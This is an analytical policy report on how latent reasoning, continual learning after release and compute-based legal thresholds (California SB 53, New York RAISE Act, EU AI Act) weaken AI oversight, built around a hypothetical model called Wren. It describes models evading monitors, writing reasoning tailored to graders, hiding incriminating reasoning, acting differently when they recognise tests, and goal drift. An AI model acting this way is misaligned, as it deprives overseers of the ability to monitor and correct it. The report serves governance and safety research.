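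The old provision promised very little, so staff mostly lose a warning. Those who read version 3.0 would have known that the company expected monitoring to fail at some point, and would have seen that point described. Version 3.1 is firmer in another way, because it allows high-risk internal use of a model at the stealth level only if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. If no safeguard worked on Wren, the company might have to give up using it that way.

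A gradual loss of readability might fall outside the testing rules entirely, because only gains in capability require a new full assessment. A later version of a released model that was much harder to monitor but no more capable would not need one.

### OpenAI's reliance on written reasoning

OpenAI depends on monitoring in its daily work more than its framework suggests. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. The paper notes that a monitor can also look at a model's actions or its activations (the internal numbers it produces while working), but that OpenAI has so far relied on the chain of thought as well.

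OpenAI said on 18 November that it relies more heavily on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain of a model's alignment then. It added that the Hugging Face incident showed why isolation alone is not enough. Latent reasoning would therefore weaken monitoring at the stage when OpenAI most needs it.

OpenAI also tries to keep training from making a model's written reasoning misleading. Its September guidelines on reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express reports, recommend that the automated graders that score a model's attempts not see its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score while it continues to misbehave.

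Developers already try to avoid grading chains of thought during training, but they have done it by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders could see the chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. According to the review, Anthropic also accidentally graded chains of thought while training models including Mythos and Opus 4.6. That it was an accident suggests Anthropic means to follow the same practice, but is weak evidence that it has promised to.

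Wren's developer could fully follow the rule of hiding the reasoning from graders and still have nothing to monitor, because the rule protects a chain of thought only if the model produces one.

### Advice in 2025 and results in 2026

In July 2025, researchers from several AI laboratories had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that developers might lose this safeguard. They acknowledged that monitoring misses some misbehaviour, but recommended more research and investment in it alongside existing safety methods. Because they thought monitorability might be fragile, they also recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. The choice of architecture is one of those decisions. Pachocki and several of his OpenAI colleagues were among the co-authors (Gizmodo, *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*).

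OpenAI has taken up much of this advice. It measures monitorability during training and before release, publishes results, and says it limited looping in Astra to preserve legibility. But a developer can consider how a design affects monitorability and still choose the less readable design. Google DeepMind's current framework does not even require the company to consider this effect.

The published results have been discouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,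 OpenAI found in November that Astra's successor was even harder to monitor in some tests.

Most of the evidence on Astra comes from tests in which staff told the model to avoid detection. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection and monitoring as "an additional layer". It also concluded that it needs ways to audit a model's alignment besides reading the chain of thought.

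Looping may not be the main cause of the decline. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI's November study partly supports him. It found that models whose underlying network predicts text better do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write. But it also found that some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning. The researchers call their measurements imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

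According to Inc. Russia's summary of OpenAI's research, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation to answer. A company that handles millions of requests therefore also has a financial reason to choose the larger, less readable model, even if it never changes its architecture.

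### Nobody has promised to keep reasoning readable

No leading developer appears to have promised publicly to avoid an unreadable architecture, or to announce one before adopting it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report on Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". If that line existed, it was an informal understanding. Pachocki said that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring and is working to strengthen it, but did not set a limit on looping. Meta comes closest to such a promise. It commits to disclosing training changes that reduce interpretability, but does so in its report on a major release, after it has built the model.

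Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, with careful technical specifications as well as political will. A specification could limit how many steps a model takes between one written word and the next. That would restrict looping directly, but it would not stop a model from leaving things out of what it writes.

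OpenAI's proposal of 30 November for shared limits on AI would make reliable monitoring the focus of the first threshold. Such a rule would allow any architecture, but a developer whose system's reasoning can't be read would have to show that it could monitor the system by other means. According to the Turkish news site Anews, OpenAI also called on other leading developers to commit never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. OpenAI has not made the monitoring threshold a binding commitment.

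Perplexity could provide some warning, at least for familiar models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without written reasoning. draganover asks all frontier developers to publish, as OpenAI has done, how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can complete without written reasoning. A new architecture could change this relationship, so that two models with the same perplexity differ greatly in how much they can do without writing out their reasoning.

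### Whether other methods could fill the gap

Developers could still monitor the actions of a system whose reasoning they cannot read. In one British government test, reported by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of simulated security work in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full reasoning. This suggests that monitoring Wren by its actions could still catch many violations. But OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference, and two models from the same family may share blind spots. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

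Tests before release also give useful evidence about how models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. In one study, models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use. In principle, none of these approaches requires readable reasoning.

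Researchers use a model's reasoning to interpret its test results. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and researchers often learn that it has recognised one because it writes down its suspicion. Exame reports that six models in an OpenAI study wrote down such suspicions in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. Wren might be just as suspicious, but its evaluators would see only good behaviour and have to guess the reason for it.

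Interpretability could in theory solve this problem by reading the internal numbers directly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring, which checks those numbers for signs of misbehaviour. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements of 16 November under which researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to assess whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. These are plans, and they concern models that still write most of their reasoning in words. Researchers can compare what they find inside such a model with what it has written, but with Wren they would have no text to compare.

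Developers may also be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports on an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that reveals more about its answer. This is measured by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a reader would otherwise have an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no answer, and can guess it 90% of the time after reading the reasoning, the reasoning has supplied about half a bit of information out of a possible one. The method improved monitoring of all three tested models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. It also improved monitoring of models that had not been degraded, including by monitors that read internal activations.

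This is the most hopeful of the 2026 results for models like Astra, because it suggests that a developer could repair some of the damage done in training. It does not help in the same way with Wren, which produces no text to reward. Google DeepMind's safety team expects to rely next on AI control, which includes measures like narrow permissions. These do not require anyone to read a system's reasoning, but they restrict the useful work it can do.

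## Models that keep learning after release

Latent reasoning removes the text that monitors read. Continual learning causes a more basic problem. A system that learns from its customers, as the hypothetical Wren does, can gain a dangerous ability or become less cautious without anyone releasing a new version.

### Three ways a system can change in use

Some systems seem to learn even though the model's weights stay the same. An assistant may store facts about a user, or look up documents, and add that text to the model's input before it answers. If a stored document causes harm, the operator can delete it, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out.

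A model can also adapt within a single conversation. If a user shows it three messages in an invented code, it may be able to read a fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effects end with the conversation unless someone saves them as notes.

Continual learning in the strict sense changes a model's weights. This is difficult because a network stores what it has learned across all its weights, so new training overwrites earlier learning. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI. The same weights hold the effects of a model's safety training, so the model could lose those too.

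| Form of learning | What changes | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | Text outside the model | Until someone deletes it | Delete the text |
| In-context learning | The model's internal numbers during a conversation | Until the conversation ends | Start a new conversation |
| Weight updates | The model itself | Until later learning overwrites it | Go back to an earlier copy; nobody can reliably remove a single lesson |

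Stored notes can also affect safety. A model that accumulates laboratory notes might become much more useful to a novice, even though its weights have not changed since the developer tested them.

### Research methods and their results

The July 2026 paper *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on sequences of tasks in which either the subject or the facts change over time. One method, online reinforcement learning, adjusts the weights while the model is in use, so the next request goes to a slightly different model. This method adapted best when facts changed but got worse when the rewards were noisy. Customers' ratings would probably be noisy, since people often approve of wrong answers.

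No method did well in every setting. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, built up knowledge steadily but resisted new updates. Methods that change the model's prompt adapted quickly but lost earlier abilities.

*In-Cell Learning* (August 2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in use is "loss of certification", because benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one set of stored numbers, the model's weights. Its method is designed to let a model learn without changing the released file. Developers often shrink a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 codes. If code 3 stands for 0.3, every value from 0.25 to 0.35 might round to it. A weight could then move from 0.30 to 0.33 as the model learned, and the file would still contain a 3. The paper proves that its training can never move a weight outside the range that rounds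 to its original code. It supports six of the other seven steps in its argument with measurements and leaves one open.

A safety reviewer needs to know more than whether the model's file has changed. The running model has learned something, so it may behave differently from the one the reviewer tested, even though an inspector comparing the files would find no difference.

### What companies have released

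In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said continual learning might be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. No leading developer appears to have announced a general-purpose frontier model whose weights change as customers use it. In January the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was still fairly far off. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, a March paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argues that today's systems stop learning once companies deploy them, and that people have to retrain them when conditions change.

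Some narrower products do keep learning after release. Datawizz (2026), a start-up, sells a service that turns customers' corrections and complaints into training data for specialised language models. The service checks each update against real requests before release, and the company says the learning is "configurable, not always-on". Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec has added continual learning to its image-recognition software for factories.

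Ordinary models also change after release, through updates that customers may not notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how providers update hosted models without changing the version name. The provider can still test each update before releasing it, which it could not do with a system that learned from every request.

### How a test result goes out of date

As a hypothetical example of the delay, suppose that a score of 100 on a biology test marks the point at which a system can help a novice make a pathogen. Wren scores 70 at its release on 1 March and gains ten points a month. It reaches 100 on 1 June and 130 on 1 September, when its developer does the next six-monthly assessment. By then, customers have had a dangerous system for three months, although the March report was accurate when staff wrote it.

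A developer could allow for this by requiring a lower score at release. The highest safe score is the danger point minus the points the model will gain before the next test. If the next test is six months away, that is 100 − (10 × 6) = 40, so Wren would fail. With monthly tests, the limit would be 90 and Wren would pass. But at release nobody knows the monthly gain. The developer needs a second test to estimate it, and the estimate may be wrong if Wren's customers start giving it a different kind of work.

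Separate copies make testing harder. Suppose 1,000 customers each have their own copy of Wren, and 20 of them are biology laboratories whose copies gain 25 points a month. Those copies reach 100 in early April. If evaluators pick ten copies at random, they have about an 82% chance of missing all 20. They would need to test roughly 140 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Choosing copies by what they had been used for would be better, but the developer would need records of each customer's work.

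If all customers shared one set of weights, a single test would cover everyone, but what Wren learned from the laboratories would also reach every customer, including novices.

A system can also become less safe without becoming more capable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a coding assistant that learns from users who object when it refuses a request. Most of these users have good reasons for asking, such as testing their own security. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to give in, even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to recognise when it is being tested and be more careful then.

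### Google DeepMind's warning about goal drift

Google DeepMind's research plan discusses models that learn while in use in a short passage on goal drift. Shah and colleagues write that theories of intelligence typically imply that an intelligent agent can learn about its surroundings quickly while it acts. A language model might reason so powerfully while answering that it improves its own concepts of the world. Its goals could then change, because it learned them in terms of the old concepts. For example, a system trained to protect "users" might change its concept of what a user is.

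They add that in-context learning could drastically change a model's abilities and tendencies, "potentially invalidating any training-based safety". Even a model whose weights are fixed might therefore behave in ways its training had not prepared it for.

In the plan, Shah and colleagues nevertheless set the problem aside for three reasons. First, reasoning during use appeared far too weak to change a model's concepts so deeply. Second, Ajeya Cotra forecast in 2020 that AI would probably lag well behind people for a long time in meta-learning, the ability to learn new tasks efficiently. Shah and colleagues note that the ARC-AGI puzzles, designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, test the same skill. Third, current architectures are less able to reason through many steps in sequence, a tradeoff that lets developers train them on large amounts of text in parallel. Shah and colleagues therefore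 suggest that the danger may not arise "without significant architectural innovation".

Some of this evidence is weaker than it was in April 2025. Models have become much better at ARC-AGI puzzles, and the looping that OpenAI used to a limited extent in Astra lets a model take more sequential steps before writing each word. Both developments weaken the reasons for leaving the problem until later, though neither proves that goals will drift.

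The plan says it is important to keep monitoring AI's meta-learning ability, so that the company notices when the risk becomes more plausible. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published such monitoring. The safety tests summarized in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, machine learning research and deceptive alignment. The capability index that its safety team helped Epoch AI build measures how well models perform, not how fast they learn. Evaluators could measure learning speed by giving a model an unfamiliar task and recording how quickly its score rises with practice.

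The passage does not quite cover Wren, because Wren's weights change as it learns. Shah and colleagues do not expect AI systems to edit their own weights in the foreseeable future, and they also leave the risks of this to later research. But they list "online training after deployment" among the techniques for making a model behave well in new situations. A developer that used this technique would be changing a released model to make it safer, and would still need to check what else had changed.

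### Rules on retesting

Google DeepMind promises on its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle", but in practice its results refer to particular versions. In 2025, for instance, it concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of its critical levels "up to version 06-17". It also planned more frequent tests because the model's cyber abilities had risen significantly. More frequent tests would suit Wren, but each result would need a date and the copy's name as well as a version number.

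The other companies' frameworks also leave gaps. OpenAI's covers small updates that produce unexpectedly large gains, but only if someone notices them. Anthropic reports on risk every three to six months. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer 0% for evaluation frequency because its framework sets no interval in time or compute. That developer typically repeats its tests as a model "nears or completes training", a stage Wren never reaches.

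The European Union's code of practice addresses learning systems more directly. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, lists "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks" among the possible sources of large-scale risk. Developers that sign the code must consider these sources when they identify a model's risks. But the code does not prescribe a test for adaptive learning or include it among the four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

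Signatories must also leave a safety margin that accounts for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". In the invented example, that margin would be 60 points for a six-month wait. Signatories must monitor a model while it is on the market, for example through user feedback and logs. Before release, they must describe how they plan to develop it over the next six months, which would presumably include letting it learn from customers.

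If a model's abilities or tendencies change materially, a signatory must reassess it and update its report to the European AI Office within a reasonable time of learning about the change. For its most capable models, it must provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. So without earlier signs of trouble, Wren's developer could wait until September to update its report.

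A stricter rule requires the developer to assess deliberate changes fully before putting them on the market. It is unclear how this would apply to Wren, because its developer deliberately built a system that learns but did not choose each lesson. Wren could hardly learn from customers if every lesson counted as a deliberate change, but the rule would give almost no protection against this kind of change if none did.

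The developer would at least find it hard to argue that the altered Wren was a new model, exempt from the duties that applied to the original. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes European guidelines under which anything a provider develops from the same large pretraining run remains the same model, even after release. The guidelines also require assessment to continue throughout the model's life.

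METR's example, which it does not present as an ideal, adds quick tests at several points, including each doubling of effective compute, the end of each post-training phase and the moment a model shows new abilities on benchmarks. Only the last of these would clearly apply to Wren while it is learning, and somebody would have to be running the benchmarks to notice the new abilities.

### Safety cases that change with the system

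A developer could also keep the safety case up to date for as long as the system is in use, as aviation, rail and nuclear companies already do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends this after examining Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme against its overseers. It says a safety case should state which events require a new assessment and when its argument stops being valid. Wren's safety case, for example, might stop being valid once Wren had learned from more than a million customer requests since its last full test.

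*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how to keep a safety case current. Under its approach, staff compare each version with the previous one, link each safety claim to a measurement with an alert level, and keep dated records. They also need a way to return to an earlier version.

*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of change, the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different kinds of response:

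D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the kind of response a version of the model gives, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If 30 of 1,000 test requests get a different kind of response after an update, D is 3%. The paper recommends using both a fixed set of requests and a fresh set.

The measure would miss Wren's most dangerous change. If Wren answered a question about pathogens badly in March and well in June, it would have answered both times, so D would be zero. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends scoring the content of the answers too. Slow change could also go unnoticed. If each daily update altered 0.1% of responses, no single day's change would look alarming, but after 180 days as many as 18% of responses could differ from those at release. A developer should therefore compare each version with the one it originally tested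 as well as with the previous day's.

Combining the results of even a good set of tests can hide a change in a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all. They then tested traits such as self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and willingness to help with harmful requests. A single overall score would have missed the drift because it was concentrated in particular traits. When the researchers' tool detects nothing, its output also gives the size of change it could have missed, which is more useful than a report of "no change" alone.

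The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a system moves too far from the version evaluators tested. This distance is hard to define. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that limits on how far the weights move cannot by themselves prevent changes in the internal activity that produces refusals. The initiative also proposes keeping safety behaviour in a separate part of the model that does not learn, but says that none of its proposals is fully developed.

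Frequent testing might teach the system to pass tests. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, but the result would not show what a customer could later teach the system. They could partly solve that problem by also testing a second copy after it had learned from specialist material. This would resemble Anthropic's 2023 practice of judging a model by what it could do after a little fine-tuning.

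The comparison with other industries has limits too. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) explains that makers of automated vehicles can use evidence from the road to correct a safety argument before the risk becomes unreasonable. Cars have many small faults and near misses that engineers can learn from. There might be no such warning before an AI system helps someone make a pathogen. For this reason, Shah and colleagues reject waiting to observe harm, at least when the possible harm is severe.

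A more cautious design would collect lessons from customers but apply them only in batches. Chishti and colleagues propose checkpoints that block an update until it meets set standards for safety and performance. Their proposal is for businesses that use another company's model, but a developer could do the same with its own. If Wren learned in monthly batches, its developer could test each one before customers received it, and the June version might never go on sale. Wren would be up to a month out of date, and might lose customers to a competitor whose system learned immediately.

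## Compute thresholds in law and companies pursuing other methods

A developer that tests every update before release may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it matters whether the law holds both to the same rules. California, New York and the European Union all have laws on the most advanced AI models, and all three use training compute to help decide which models they cover. A company that reached transformative AI by a method that used much less training compute could fall outside the California and New York laws, and then neither would require it to have a safety framework. The European law lets officials include such a company, but only once someone has noticed it.

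### Who the laws cover

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a company to publish a framework only if it meets three conditions. First, it must have a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Second, training the model must take more than 10²⁶ operations. Third, the company and its affiliates must have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

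The compute figure includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It therefore covers the long training stage that produces a reasoning model, but the computation a model does while answering is not listed.

A company that passes the first two tests but not the revenue test has lighter duties. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report on matters such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. It does not have to publish a framework or a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk.

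New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions almost word for word, including both figures. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the compute-based definition of large developers with the revenue test.

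New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. But it exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. That exemption matters little while frontier training is too expensive for most universities, but it would matter more if somebody found a cheap method.

The EU AI Act has no revenue test and sorts models into two layers, the first of which is general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule-of-thumb threshold of 10²³ FLOP for this layer, applied to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model below that threshold can still qualify if it is general enough.

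The second layer, general-purpose models with systemic risk, carries the heavier duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

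The European figure, 10²⁵, is a tenth of the American one. In California, the law does not cover a model below 10²⁶, whatever it can do. In Europe, the rules tied to the threshold apply to a model above 10²⁵ unless its developer successfully argues for an exemption, and they can also apply to a model below it because of its capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, a definition that does not depend on how a model is built.

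| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly for those who sign the code of practice |
| Publication of material changes | Within 30 days, with reasons | Within 30 days, with reasons | Code requires signatories to send updates to the AI Office |
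| Who can change the definitions | Legislature, on yearly advice | Legislature, on yearly advice from 2028 | Commission, for thresholds and criteria |
| Can officials include a model below the figure? | No | No express power | Yes |

### What happens when the technology changes

Both American laws require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. As with OpenAI's compliance document, a breakthrough does not by itself start the 30-day period.

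The framework must also explain how the company revisits it, including "any criteria that trigger updates". A company could name a new architecture as one of those criteria, but neither law requires this. The penalties may even discourage it, because New York can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, so a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one.

California can't adapt its definitions quickly. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* says the first report is due on 1 January 2027. If the hypothetical Wren came to light in February 2027, the next scheduled report would be almost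 eleven months away, and the Legislature would still have to pass a bill.

Legislators had considered faster ways to update what the law covers. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have let a state board update the range of models covered, but the governor vetoed it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), a previous version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns. They also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

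New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law. The office may consider further reporting requirements, but the act gives it no express power to change the definitions or designate a smaller model. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends.

The European Commission can amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks without a new statute. It can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to reflect developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". According to its *Article 52* page, the Commission can also update the criteria for designating individual models, which already include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

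### The European code of practice

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the relevant articles of the AI Act, which require developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The requirement to write a framework comes from the code of practice, not the Act itself. Developers can use the code to demonstrate that they meet the Act's requirements. A company that does not sign the code must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

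Signatories must assess their framework every twelve months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it has been or will be undermined. One example the code gives is a material change in how the signatory develops its models, if the change could foreseeably make the risk from one of them unacceptable. This comes closer to naming a paradigm shift than anything in the American laws.

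A signatory that believed its new method was safe could conclude that the example's condition did not apply. The example also concerns only the signatory's own way of developing models, so a rival's breakthrough would have to qualify on some other ground, such as a serious incident involving a similar model. After revising its framework, a signatory has five business days to give the AI Office the new version.

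The code also requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four they must all assess. They must consider possible harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and take account of what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Signatories can list a risk even if it isn't measurable, whereas OpenAI requires risks in its Tracked Categories to be measurable. If many copies of Wren began to act together in ways no single copy did, a signatory could list the risk before it had a test for it.

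### A dangerous system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose Wren took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4. Its developer's previous best model took 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as Wren. By June, Wren can break into many well-defended systems without human help, which meets the Critical threshold in the developer's own framework.

Neither Wren nor the older model is a frontier model under SB 53. Wren used a hundredth of the compute needed to qualify and the older model used a tenth, so the company is not a frontier developer, however much it earns. It also would not have to report a serious incident. The law encourages reports about models below the compute threshold, but only from companies that are already frontier developers. On the day of the test result, the company could delete its framework from its website without breaking SB 53. The same would be true under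 the RAISE Act from January 2027.

The outcome is only slightly different if Wren belongs to a large company that also has models above 10²⁶. That company must publish a framework, but only for the larger models. If the company chooses to cover Wren too, that promise has some legal force, because California and New York both forbid large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. New York's fines for breaking a framework might also apply, though it is unclear whether they cover breaches involving a model below the compute threshold. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

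If staff had made Wren by adding 10²⁴ FLOP of a new kind of training to a model that had already taken 2 × 10²⁶, the total would be 2.01 × 10²⁶ and California would count Wren as a frontier model. The European rules are similar. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that developers who distil or compress a large model must include the compute used for the original. The laws can therefore cover a model made by improving a large one with little additional compute, but the American laws miss a model built from scratch with little compute.

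Learning after release would bring Wren to the legal thresholds only slowly. If Wren used 10²³ FLOP a month to learn from its customers, and California counted all of it, Wren would need more than 82 years to reach the state's threshold of 10²⁶. It would reach the European threshold in seven and a half years. But Recital 111 describes the European total as covering computation that improves a model "prior to deployment", so on a literal reading Wren's later learning might not count.

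European law can still cover Wren based on its capabilities. Wren exceeds 10²³ FLOP and produces text, so it probably counts as a general-purpose model. If its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, it belongs in the systemic-risk class even if no presumption applies, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer might reply that a model can be expert at hacking but mediocre at everything else, and so not match the most advanced models overall.

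The Commission could then designate Wren on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Wren's autonomy would count towards designation, and having few customers might count against it. The developer could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

This route has no deadline, and it depends on the Commission learning what Wren can do. A company that has not told the Commission about a model is unlikely to volunteer its worst test results. According to the Commission's FAQ, the duties also depend on a model being placed on the EU market, so a developer that used Wren only inside its California offices might have no duties under European law, even while Wren was helping to build its successor.

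### Companies that are betting on other methods

Several well-funded companies are already trying to build advanced AI with methods that differ from those of the largest developers, or that they have not disclosed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. In its founding statement, the company named superintelligence as its only product and said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but it did not describe a technical method.

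Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to build world models. These models learn from video and other records of the physical world to predict how situations develop, and use those predictions to plan. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to develop reinforcement learning systems that learn from their own experience instead of mainly from human text. Both approaches use learning, so Google DeepMind's broad definition of the current paradigm would probably include them.

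None of the three is among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025. This is only weak evidence that they lack frameworks now, because AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence were very new at the time and any of the three could have published one since. They did not exist when sixteen companies agreed to the Seoul commitments in May 2024.

A company like these could also escape the American laws' framework requirements because of its revenue, which does not include investment. A laboratory that raised several billion dollars and sold nothing would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold even if it trained a model with 10²⁷ operations. California would treat it as a frontier developer and require it to report serious incidents, but would not require a framework. The shorter public report is due only when a model is released, so a company that built superintelligence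 without selling anything first might not have to publish anything about its model until it released it.

Revenue also doesn't count until the following calendar year. A company that first sold a powerful system in February 2027 and took in $5 billion by December would not become a large developer until January 2028. An established company with the same model would have had to follow its framework during that time.

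The definition of a foundation model creates another gap. A system that learned everything by trial and error in simulated worlds might never have been "trained on a broad data set", so its developer could argue that the law did not apply, however much compute the training took. A regulator could answer that the record of the system's experience is itself a data set, which seems reasonable, but a court might have to decide. In Europe, a world model that controlled robots and produced no text, images or video would not fit the Commission's rule of thumb, so the Commission would have to judge whether it was general enough to count.

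### Why lawmakers count operations

Compute has practical advantages as a first filter. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, because it has to reserve the chips. Outsiders can estimate the amount from the number of chips and the length of the run. Thousands of small companies can also see that the law does not apply to them without paying for tests of biological or cyber abilities.

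When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider these same advantages: whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. A threshold based on ability does badly on all three, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet and outsiders often depend on the developer's own results. The department's review will therefore tend to favour another compute threshold, even though its stated aim is to keep up with the frontier.

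The case for compute thresholds also depends on how AI advances. The Assembly committee's analysis assumes that progress "owes mostly" to scaling, so that the most advanced models generally need the most computation. This has been roughly true of language models. If it stopped being true, a compute threshold would still be simple and easy to check, but it would select the wrong models.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective even if developers only improve known methods. Google DeepMind cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that continues, performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years and 10²⁴ in about four and a half. A developer using known methods could then match today's frontier models while staying far below California's threshold. A new method might cause the same hundredfold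 fall in a single step, before the first yearly review.

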